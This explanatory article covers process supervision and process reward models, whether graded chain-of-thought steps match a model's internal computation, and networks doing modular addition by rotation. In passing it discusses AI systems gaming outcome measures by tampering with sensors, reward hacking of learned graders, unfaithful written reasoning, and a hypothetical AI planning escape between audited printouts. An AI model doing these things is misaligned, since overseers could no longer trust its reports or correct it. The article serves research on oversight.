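# Process supervision when a model's real method differs from human-legible steps

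## Process supervision and the assumption behind it

Process supervision trains large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, by having a grader score each written step of a solution. Outcome supervision, the more common method, scores only the final answer. Most of the research has used mathematics problems, where people can usually agree on what a step is and whether it is right. A language model often writes out some working before it answers such a problem, and researchers call this text the chain of thought.

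The people who first argued for grading each step of a model's reasoning wanted correct answers, but they also wanted to understand how the model works and have some control over it. A person who can approve every written step gains that understanding and control only if those steps are how the model actually reaches its answer.

A problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, shows how outcome supervision and process supervision differ. Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reproduces one model's solution. The model multiplied 3 by 2 and got six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12, which is correct. Outcome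 supervision gives this solution full marks, while process supervision accepts the first step and rejects the second.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the two rewards formally. An outcome reward is 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not. A process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, over the T written steps, where each r_t depends on the problem and the steps up to that point. The process reward is more informative for training because it locates the mistake. But every term is calculated only from text, not from what happened inside the network.

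Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a task in ordinary language. A model that learned by imitating human-written solutions, which they count as process-based training, got 22.3% of final answers wrong. A model that learned only from whether its final answers were right did about as well, getting 23.5% wrong. But among solutions with a correct final answer, human raters found at least one bad step in 11.4% of the imitating model's and 19.8% of the other model's.

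### Where the computation happens

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For each token, it makes one pass, running the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the network's activations, which are long lists of numbers, and sends them to the next layer, until the top layer produces the new token. The model then adds this token to the text and starts the next pass from the bottom layer.

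Each layer in a later pass can use activations from earlier passes, but only from lower layers. A result computed in the top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a written token. For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and argue that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps must pass through it.

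In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much serial computation a model can do between one token and the next. They count the longest possible chain of elementary operations in which each depends on the one before. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they put the upper bound at 4,490 operations for the smallest version they examined and 11,662 for the largest. The count includes every layer of additions inside a single sum over many numbers, so these figures don't represent thousands of reasoning steps. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) refine the measure and find that across openly available models it mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. Designs that carry internal states forward from token to token, bypassing the text, could increase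 it greatly.

Recent models can easily do school arithmetic in a single forward pass. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes tests that use prompts and output constraints to stop a model from writing any reasoning before its answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports results from many of these tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved 97% of 1,205 grade-school word problems and 100% of a set of plain arithmetic questions. The earlier GPT-5.5 solved 84% and 100%, respectively.

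The ability also extends beyond arithmetic. Rohan Subramani (2026) asked Astra which chemical element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Answering requires identifying the inventor, counting the letters and finding the element, but Astra could reply with only one word. It was right in all 20 attempts. When Subramani replaced "Belgrade" with a description of the city as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, accuracy fell to 70%, so the ability has a limit, though a higher one than in OpenAI's previous model.

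So a model can compute within a forward pass, through the text it writes, or partly in each. Someone reading a three-line solution to the face-mask problem cannot tell from the lines alone whether the model did the multiplication by writing them or already had the 12 before it wrote them.

### The case for grading steps

The name and much of the argument come from the research organisation Ought. In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) describe a range of machine learning systems, with process-based ones at one end and outcome-based ones at the other. In a process-based system, developers divide the task into parts that people can understand, and trainers supervise each step of the reasoning directly. In outcome-based systems, end-to-end training may shape the parts in any way that makes the final results good. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare the process-based approach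 to engineering, citing the James Webb Space Telescope, which astronomers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, even though they had no track record of very similar telescopes.

They give two reasons for preferring process supervision. First, for many important tasks, such as forecasting a vaccine's effects over several decades and much of policy, nobody can check the outcome in time to train on it. Second, systems will learn to game outcome measures. Any measure that people can write down is a stand-in for what they want, and a capable enough system may find it easier to raise the measure by tampering with the sensors than by doing the job. Uesato and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an assistant gets better satisfaction ratings by nudging its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when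 the assistant proposes it, later changes in the users' preferences don't increase the reward for that action.

Ought, however, mostly had a pipeline in mind. In its process-based version of question answering, one network turns the question into search queries, another picks out relevant extracts, and another condenses a long answer into a short one. Each network is trained separately. The steps are the system's actual method by construction, because each network has to work from what it receives. Ought concedes that the inside of each network remains outcome-based, since training selects whatever weights make the whole network perform well, and it proposes keeping these opaque parts small.

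One network writes an entire chain of thought, with the whole problem available from the first token. Nothing in the set-up forces step three to depend on step two.

OpenAI applied the idea to chains of thought. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label the steps of model-written solutions to competition-style problems, then trained a second model on the labels to act as a grader. When this grader picked the best of many candidate solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2% of test problems, a higher rate than a grader trained on final answers achieved. They also argue that process supervision has a safety benefit because it rewards a good chain of thought directly, whereas outcome supervision uses results as a proxy for good behaviour. Their experiments did not test this, because they used the grader only to rank finished solutions, not to train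 the model that wrote them.

OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), says that process supervision trains the model to "produce a chain-of-thought that is endorsed by humans" and that it "encourages the model to follow a human-approved process". These descriptions are equivalent only if the graded steps are the steps the model takes. Process supervision as a safety method depends on this assumption, which often goes unstated. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), which introduces datasets for detecting flawed reasoning, takes OpenAI's results to suggest that feedback on the chain of thought can "guide models to more faithful reasoning". But faithfulness usually means how closely the written steps match the computation that produced the answer, which OpenAI's experiments did not measure.

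Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning does "not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning process", most of which happens in the activations. They make an exception for strictly modular systems, which resemble Ought's pipelines.

### Thinking between the printouts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the same point with a timeline in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023). Suppose someone asks an AI to design cheaper lidar, the laser sensors on self-driving cars. The AI alternates between thinking and printing a step, while people audit the printouts and train it on their verdicts. The series of printouts looks like a process, but each printout can also be seen as the outcome of the black-box thinking before it. On that view, step-by-step grading is outcome supervision with the outcomes closer together. Byrnes complains that the phrase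 "process-based" conflates a plan for what people will do during training with a hope that the printouts describe the only process going on.

His complaint applies to the strong claim that approving the steps amounts to approving the method, not to every proposal that has used the name. Byrnes wrote the post after a long exchange with Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, whose version does not need the printouts to be a record of the thinking. Under Karnofsky's rules, an AI could brainstorm unobserved for five hours, provided it had no contact with the outside world during that time and its training signal came from an evaluation of its proposal made before anyone carried it out. That scheme, now also called MONA, aims to avoid rewarding an AI for the real-world consequences of its actions, and Byrnes thinks it succeeds at this, whatever its other drawbacks.

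One reply is that a single forward pass is too short for a model to do much between outputs. Byrnes says he is open to this for language models, and the limits on serial depth support it for long and difficult tasks. The reply does not help with a two-digit sum, as Astra's arithmetic scores show.

OpenAI has since moved away from grading chains of thought in training. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that some of the company's training runs had graded them by mistake. OpenAI found no clear harm, but it expects that enough pressure of this kind would make chains of thought less useful for monitoring, and it still aims to avoid grading them. Korbak and colleagues, who include several OpenAI researchers, leave the matter more open. They write that process supervision might make the text a worse guide to how a model decides, but might also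 lead models to reason in safer ways.

### Reporting and performing

The *internal method* is the computation inside the network that produces the answer, whether or not it passes through the written text. The *canonical method* is the procedure people teach and expect for a task. *Reporting* means writing steps that describe the internal method accurately. *Performing* means writing the steps of the canonical method because they score well, whatever the internal method is.

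The standard way to add 47 and 38 is column addition: 7 and 8 make 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and 4, 3 and 1 make 8, so the answer is 85. A model that uses column addition internally can write out these steps as an accurate report of its method. But networks do not always learn the method taught in schools. Researchers have found small networks that add by treating numbers as angles and rotating them. If a language model reached 85 in a similar way, an accurate report would mention angles, and steps about carrying the 1 would not describe what it did. Checking the answer could not distinguish the two reports, because both would end in 85.

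A check on the steps could favour methods that people find easy to follow. Lightman and colleagues told labellers to accept a step only if it was correct, reasonable in context, and limited to computations they could verify easily. Carrying a 1 meets that standard, but a step about rotating an angle probably does not, even if it is true. They did withhold model solutions from the labellers so as not to favour one route to the answer, which protects unusual methods as long as a person can follow them. Other graders offer less protection. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes a process reward that compares a model's steps with the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K, so steps earn reward only for resembling the canonical method.

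When a model's internal method is correct but not canonical, a reward on written steps could teach it to report that method or to write canonical steps it did not use. The incentive does not determine which. Written tokens return to the network as input, so a model that learns to write the carrying steps might come to rely on them. Its internal method would then have become the canonical one, and training would have made the assumption true. It is also possible that a network cannot put its own method into words, in which case a reward could hardly draw out a report, however generous the grader was.

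A model can write steps that differ from its real method without intending to deceive anyone. Byrnes worries about an AI that plans an escape between printouts, which requires goals of its own and some understanding of its situation. Writing textbook steps the model didn't use requires neither, because training strengthens whatever writing scores well. If textbook steps score well, the model will produce them, and perhaps nothing inside it represents the difference between those steps and its real method.

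Very small models too can give correct answers with invalid working. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 124 million parameters on synthetic school problems in which a program can check every step. The training examples contained only valid working, and the networks had no incentive to conceal anything. Yet on the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. In more than half of those invalid solutions, the grammar and arithmetic were correct and the only error was using the wrong quantities.

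Puduppully and colleagues say that they tested whether the working was a valid derivation of the answer, not whether it was a true record of the computation. A model that is performing can therefore pass their test. For example, a network that adds by rotation might write out column addition for 47 + 38. Their kind of checker would pass every line because the column addition is a valid derivation of 85, even though the network didn't use it to get the answer.

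## What a process reward model measures

Puduppully and colleagues could check every line of working with a program because their problems were synthetic. Ordinary written mathematics is much harder to check automatically, so researchers train a second language model to grade it. This process reward model, or PRM, takes a problem and a partly written solution and scores the latest step. The score's meaning depends on how the steps in the PRM's training data were labeled.

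### From a written solution to a score

Developers sample many solutions from a language model and split each one into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start every step on a new line. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, splits solutions at blank lines. A step is therefore defined by layout and need not match a stage of the network's internal computation. Each step then gets a label, usually "correct" or "incorrect", and the PRM learns to predict the labels from the text. Labelling normally stops at the first wrong step, because it is unclear what correctness would mean for steps that build on a mistake.

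Write x for the problem, y₁ to y_t for the steps so far, and c_t for the label on step t, with 1 meaning correct. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, define the score of step t as the probability

r_θ(c_t = 1 | x, y₁, …, y_t)

where θ stands for the PRM's own parameters. To calculate it, the PRM produces two numbers after each step, l₊ for "correct" and l₋ for "incorrect", and converts them into a probability, exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋)).

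The formula conditions only on text and doesn't include the activations of the network that wrote the solution. Two networks that write the same steps therefore get the same scores, whatever each did internally. Better labels would help a PRM judge mathematics more accurately, but it still wouldn't measure whether the written steps reflect how the network reached its answer.

To compare whole solutions, developers need one score for each. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores together, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. The product slightly disadvantages long solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a five-step solution gets 0.77 and a ten-step solution gets 0.60. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference (77.6% of problems solved, against 78.2% with the product). Developers can then use the solution scores to pick the best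 of N finished solutions (best-of-N) or as a reward for training the model that writes them.

### What the labels record

PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human judgements, has about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. The labelling instructions, which OpenAI published with the data, require more than correctness. To get the top rating, a step must be something a smart person might reasonably try, and a labeller should be able to verify it in about 30 seconds. If checking it would take pencil and paper, the labeller should mark it bad because the model hasn't explained it well enough. Labellers should also mark a step bad if it relies on a theorem too obscure to find with a quick web search or attempts something unreasonable for the problem.

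A PRM800K label records whether a step is correct and whether a particular kind of reader can follow it quickly. The instructions allow a sensible attempt that later fails, and they would allow an unusual route made of easy steps, since they don't prescribe the canonical method. But a correct step about rotating angles would probably fail the 30-second test.

Uesato and colleagues used a narrower test, asking annotators to find the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. An odd but valid step passes by this definition. However, the annotators could see GSM8K's reference solution, which could have made a departure from it look like a mistake.

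The choice of solutions to label matters too. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, to get the most from expensive human work. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer. The dataset therefore contains many plausible mistakes and far fewer complete, correct solutions, whether the method was familiar or unfamiliar.

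Monte Carlo labelling replaces the human reader with repeated sampling. In the version Zhang and colleagues used, a language model writes eight continuations from each step, and a program compares their final answers with the known one. Under "hard" labelling, the step counts as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. Under "soft" labelling, its label is the fraction that succeed, so six successes out of eight give 0.75. Zhang and colleagues point out that these labels estimate the chance of future success rather than the correctness of the current step.

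In principle, this method accepts any useful step, however strange it looks, because nobody has to recognise it. It can also accept false steps. In the face-mask problem, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer, 12. If one of eight continuations from that step reached 12, its hard label would be "correct". A sound step, meanwhile, gets a bad label when the model writing the continuations cannot carry on from it, which seems most likely for methods that are rare in that model's training data.

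Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on different kinds of labels, including some from a model judge, a large language model prompted to check each step. They tested the PRMs in two ways. The first was ProcessBench, which requires a grader to find the first error in a solution or recognise that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on error-free ones. The second was best-of-8 selection, in which the PRM's scores are used to choose one of eight sampled solutions.

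| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench, average F1 | Error-free olympiad solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 87.3% | 64.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd, an earlier public dataset) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 93.8% | 64.3% |

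The Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels produced a grader that rejected more than half of the error-free olympiad solutions, although this kind of label does not inherently favor any method. The Math-Shepherd labels produced a grader that accepted solutions much more often, but it found the first error in only 7.4% of the flawed olympiad solutions. These differences hardly affect best-of-8 scores, and none of the four graders beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%.

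Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions where the model judge and the Monte Carlo estimate agreed on the location of the error. This removed about 60% of the data and gave much better error detection than Monte Carlo labels alone. It may also have removed some unusual valid steps, since a judge that marks an unfamiliar step as wrong will disagree with sampling that shows the step leads to the answer.

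Implicit rewards, used in the 2025 training method PRIME, need no step labels. Gadetsky and colleagues describe this as learning a PRM directly from outcome rewards. Developers train a model π to distinguish solutions with right answers from solutions with wrong ones, and define its score for a solution y as β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), where π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum over tokens. The reward for a step is the part of the sum that comes from that step's tokens.

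A step then earns reward when its wording is more probable under the model trained on outcomes than under the reference model. An unusual method that regularly produced right answers could score well, since this comparison does not inherently favour canonical steps. But if nearly all the successful solutions in the sample use the textbook method, textbook wording could earn reward simply for appearing in them.

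Gadetsky and colleagues' method needs no human labels or known answers. It places "correct" and "incorrect" marks after the steps of a solution and uses the probabilities that an existing language model assigns to those marks to label the steps. The resulting PRM locates the first error in a solution up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model used directly as a judge. Because the labels depend on the language model's probabilities, this method, like a model judge, could favour familiar ways of solving a problem.

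### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

The early comparisons used human step labels, and the first, by Uesato and colleagues, had them for only 1,560 solutions. They used their PRM to choose among 96 solutions to each problem from a model trained to imitate human-written working. Final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 14.1%, and the share of correct-answer solutions with at least one bad step fell from 11.4% to 3.5%.

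A reward model trained only on final answers did nearly as well, bringing the two figures to 14.8% and 4.4%. Uesato and colleagues found that its step-by-step predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77%. They suspect that recognising a good step is easier to learn than working out the answer internally, and they warn that this might not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps less reliably lead to bad answers.

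The paper's best model was trained against this kind of outcome-based reward model. It reached 12.7% final-answer error and 3.4% reasoning error, compared with 16.8% and 14.0% for the best earlier results. The reasoning figures are noisy because they come from 200 solutions per model. The 3.4% could range from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step.

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems and much more data. For each of 500 test problems, they sampled up to 1,860 solutions and had a grader choose one. The outcome-trained grader did only slightly better than a majority vote. The PRM clearly beat both, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the PRM was right 72.9% of the time, the outcome-trained grader 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

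The two graders had trained on different solutions, so the difference in their results could not be attributed to label type alone. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large PRM in place of human labellers and trained smaller graders on the same solutions with either step labels or outcome labels. Step labels gave better results at every data size tested.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* includes a hand-picked example in which the generating model had to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. It succeeded about once in a thousand attempts, but the process reward model (PRM) still gave its highest score to a correct solution, which ended at −√3. A PRM can therefore recognise a solution that the generating model almost never finds. But that solution was a long chain of standard trigonometric identities, and a teacher would know each step even though the sequence was rare.

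### Process rewards in reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. PRMs can supply the reward for this training, but DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labelling gave unsatisfactory results and human labelling does not scale. It also reported that a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds text that scores well without reasoning any better. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek still considered PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding search.

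*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble in a smaller project later that year. The project tested several ways of splitting the text into steps and several sources of reward, including model judges and rules that checked intermediate values. None of them helped at any of the three model sizes or on either dataset. Any plausible reward was specific to one kind of task, such as linear algebra, and did not suit another, such as logical inference.

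Outcome rewards appear to be the norm. In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues wrote that most popular reinforcement learning frameworks give a single outcome reward for the entire response. OpenAI's aim of keeping graders away from chains of thought also suggests this. However, *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) lists seven recent systems, including Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2, that use more detailed feedback than a final-answer check. That feedback includes methods such as self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, so the list does not show that all seven train against PRMs. Leading companies publish little about their rewards, and some unpublished training may well use step scores.

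### Credit for plausible mistakes and for length

PRMs often approve steps that are wrong but look right. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, report that a widely used 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM correctly classified 95% of the correct steps in a standard test set but only 31% of the incorrect ones. They trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, because even a failed solution usually has many good steps before its first mistake. Their training method, PRISM, trains a PRM to rank a correct step above an incorrect one that could follow the same text. It reduced the share of incorrect steps that were approved from 69.3% to 47.1%.

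They also show why these errors matter so much in best-of-N selection. Suppose a grader simply approves or rejects whole solutions. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct and α the share of incorrect ones that the grader approves. If the grader approves every correct solution, then as N grows, the chance of selecting a correct one approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the chance is about 46%, and more samples cannot raise it. If the grader approves no incorrect solutions but rejects many correct ones, the chance still approaches 100%, but getting there takes more samples.

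In best-of-N sampling, a grader could reject every valid solution by an unfamiliar method with almost no loss in performance, as long as the sample included some canonical solutions. This gives developers a good reason to worry less about rejected correct steps, but those are the errors that matter for reporting an unusual internal method. If the same grader supplied the training reward, it would never reward the unfamiliar method.

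Length can also affect scores. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite solution steps in more words without changing their meaning, and the same PRM generally gave the longer versions higher scores. They then corrected the scores with a fixed length penalty and a second model trained to estimate the effect of length. In a best-of-16 test on competition problems, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the chosen solutions were on average 44% shorter.

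Other tests give mixed results on how general this is. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports that style changes that preserved meaning barely moved the scores of two PRMs. Shihab and colleagues found that inserting redundant steps could raise scores, with large differences between PRMs. The effect also depends on how developers combine step scores. If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, adding two restatements that score 0.95 each to four steps averaging 0.8 raises the solution's score to 0.85. If it is the product, any added step scoring below 1 lowers it.

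In simple arithmetic, a process reward model that scores longer solutions higher would tend to reward a model for writing out steps it didn't use over accurately reporting how it got the answer. Writing out column addition takes several lines, while accurately stating that the network produced 85 in a single forward pass takes one.

### Valid but unusual steps

Few studies have directly tested whether PRMs mark down steps that are valid but unusual. The closest test is one part of *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether PRMs handle different correct solutions consistently. It uses 165 test cases, kept after a reasoning model wrote alternative solutions and the incorrect ones were filtered out. Open-source PRMs averaged 95.3 out of 100, close to the human score of 96.2. The lowest score was 86.1.

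That result counts against any claim that PRMs accept only one textbook solution. It is weaker evidence about truly unfamiliar methods, because Song and colleagues selected solutions for being correct, not for being strange. Leniency may also explain part of the result, since these solutions contain no errors and a grader that approves almost everything will score well on them. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 99.7 here, but Agrawal and colleagues found that the same PRM approved more than two thirds of incorrect steps.

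*Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), which sorts reasoning into six patterns, found that PRMs did significantly worse on rarer patterns, such as breaking a problem into parts, than on common ones, such as straightforward deduction. It attributes this to the scarcity of the rarer patterns in PRM training data. One grader, Skywork-PRM-7B, correctly classified 93.0% of incorrect steps but only 22.7% of correct ones. The same grader had scored 93.2 on Song and colleagues' alternative solutions, so a grader's apparent tolerance can depend a great deal on the test.

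Even the order of valid steps can affect a score. Shihab and colleagues rearranged steps where the logic allowed it and discarded cases that human annotators judged invalid. For some PRMs, the link between score and correctness weakened, although the answers had not changed.

More evidence comes from reasoning models, whose chains of thought look quite different from textbook solutions and often include a mistake that is later corrected. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) compares how often three PRMs accepted solutions that reached the correct answer, with and without such a mistake. With the mistake, acceptance fell from 98% to 88% for one PRM, from 93% to 59% for another and from 79% to 27% for the third. The corrected mistakes are real errors, so the drop is not purely a penalty for unusual style.

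Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, studied what a PRM responds to. They used a Qwen PRM to choose each next step from five candidates. This greatly improved the accuracy of standard mathematical models, but it did not help three reasoning models and sometimes lowered their accuracy, by up to 14%. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into separate features, and found 50 features that were more active on text from reasoning models. Forty responded to spacing, punctuation and other formatting, and the other ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of mathematical discussion. The study covers one PRM and does not prove that the formatting features caused the bad choices, but it suggests that an unusual presentation could change a score even when the mathematics is sound.

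Some grading schemes score a solution by the standard steps it covers. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gives human graders a rubric worth up to 7 points for the process, calculated as 7 × M/N, where N is the number of standard steps and M is how many of them the solution covers. A correct solution that uses another method could cover very few. Model judges can also be too generous. In a case from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a Gemini model treated a fragment of a student's work as a complete alternative method and gave it roughly full credit, although the expert rubric required explicit steps that were missing.

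To create difficult incorrect examples for PRISM's training data, Agrawal and colleagues take a later step from a solution and present it as the next step at an earlier point. They count this step as wrong because it comes too early, though they acknowledge that it may be mathematically valid. Their example is writing down the root of a quadratic equation before the simplifications that lead to it. A network that computes 47 + 38 in one forward pass has the answer before it writes any working. If it reported this accurately by writing 85 first, a PRM trained on such examples would tend to score that line below the first line of column addition.

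## Small networks that do arithmetic by rotation

The clearest examples of networks getting right answers by an unfamiliar method are models far smaller than a chatbot, each trained on one kind of arithmetic problem. Most of them do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around at a fixed value called the modulus, as hours do at 12. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Most people working by hand would add the two numbers and subtract the modulus if the total reaches or exceeds it.

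The task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions modulo 113, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest. The network receives each number as a separate symbol rather than as digits, so it has no columns to carry between, and nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. Training corrects only the network's final answers.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network that language models use, on 30% of these questions. It soon got every training question right but still failed on the others, because it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen questions climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues then studied the network's weights and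 activations to find out what method it had learned.

### Adding angles on a circle

The network first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each input symbol. An attention mechanism combines information about the two inputs, a and b, and 512 simple units called neurons transform the result. A final step scores every candidate answer c from 0 to 112, and the network outputs the one with the highest score.

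Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings place the numbers around circles. Each circle has a frequency, a whole number k that sets how far apart consecutive numbers sit. Write w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus. The embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. Attention and the neurons then combine the coordinates of a and b according to two identities from school trigonometry:

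cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results are the coordinates of a point at angle w(a + b). The final step scores each candidate by

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns. With a prime modulus such as 113, this happens only when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of the modulus. The method needs no separate step to subtract the modulus, because a full turn returns to the starting point. The network computes this cosine at several frequencies and adds the scores. Nanda and colleagues' main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

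For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. At k = 1 the seven numbers are 360/7 = 51.4 degrees apart, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the angle for 1. The network uses cosines and sines instead of degrees. These are −0.901 and 0.434 for 3, and −0.223 and −0.975 for 5. The first identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62 and the second gives 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees.

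At k = 2, consecutive numbers are 102.9 degrees apart. This changes the order of the numbers around the circle, so different wrong answers are next to the right one.

| Candidate c | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum of the two | Sum with k = 3 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
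| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick 1, but its lead over 0 and 2 is only 0.38. Adding a second frequency widens the lead to 1.60, because 0 and 2 score poorly on the new circle. Modulo 7 has only three different frequencies, and using all three gives every wrong candidate the same low score.

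Extra frequencies matter more when the modulus is large. Modulo 113, any single frequency gives two wrong candidates a score of 0.998, so a little noise could put one of them ahead. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of removing frequencies from the input weights of networks trained on addition modulo 31. Average accuracy was 23% when they kept only the two strongest frequencies, 57% with four and 97% with eight.

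### Evidence from inside the network

Nanda and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence that their network works this way. The first was periodic patterns. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and in the transform of the embeddings, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had more than negligible strength. Five of the six appeared again later in the network, where attention weights and neuron activations rose and fell regularly as a and b changed.

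They then found that the weights that turn neuron activations into scores act almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along each direction, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' combined activity. A weighted sum of the five terms cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

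Individual neurons also fitted this account. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation.

This evidence shows that the pattern is present, but a network can contain a pattern without using it. The fourth kind of evidence came from ablations, causal interventions that remove or replace part of a network to test whether its output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores greatly increased the network's error, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues blocked the ten directions between the neurons and the scores, the network's loss, its measure of error, rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

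The same operations showed that the network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes of training, without using the key frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it relied on them increasingly to answer the training questions but still did badly on unseen ones. It then lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen questions jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than a memorised table. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, their networks did not grok.

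For thousands of passes, this network answered every training question correctly while its method changed from memorization to rotation. A grader that saw only those answers would not have detected the change.

The frequencies a network uses seem to depend largely on chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed a simplified network in which every neuron starts with a small random amount of every frequency. The frequency that starts strongest and has the best alignment between the neuron's input and output weights grows fastest, until it dominates that neuron. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

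### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the method above the "clock" and described another that they called the "pizza". Both start with numbers on a circle. The clock has to multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b, which an attention mechanism can do. Zhong, Liu and colleagues also trained networks whose fixed attention could only add the two embeddings. They found that these networks use the average of the two points, which lies inside the circle, where the slices of a pizza would be.

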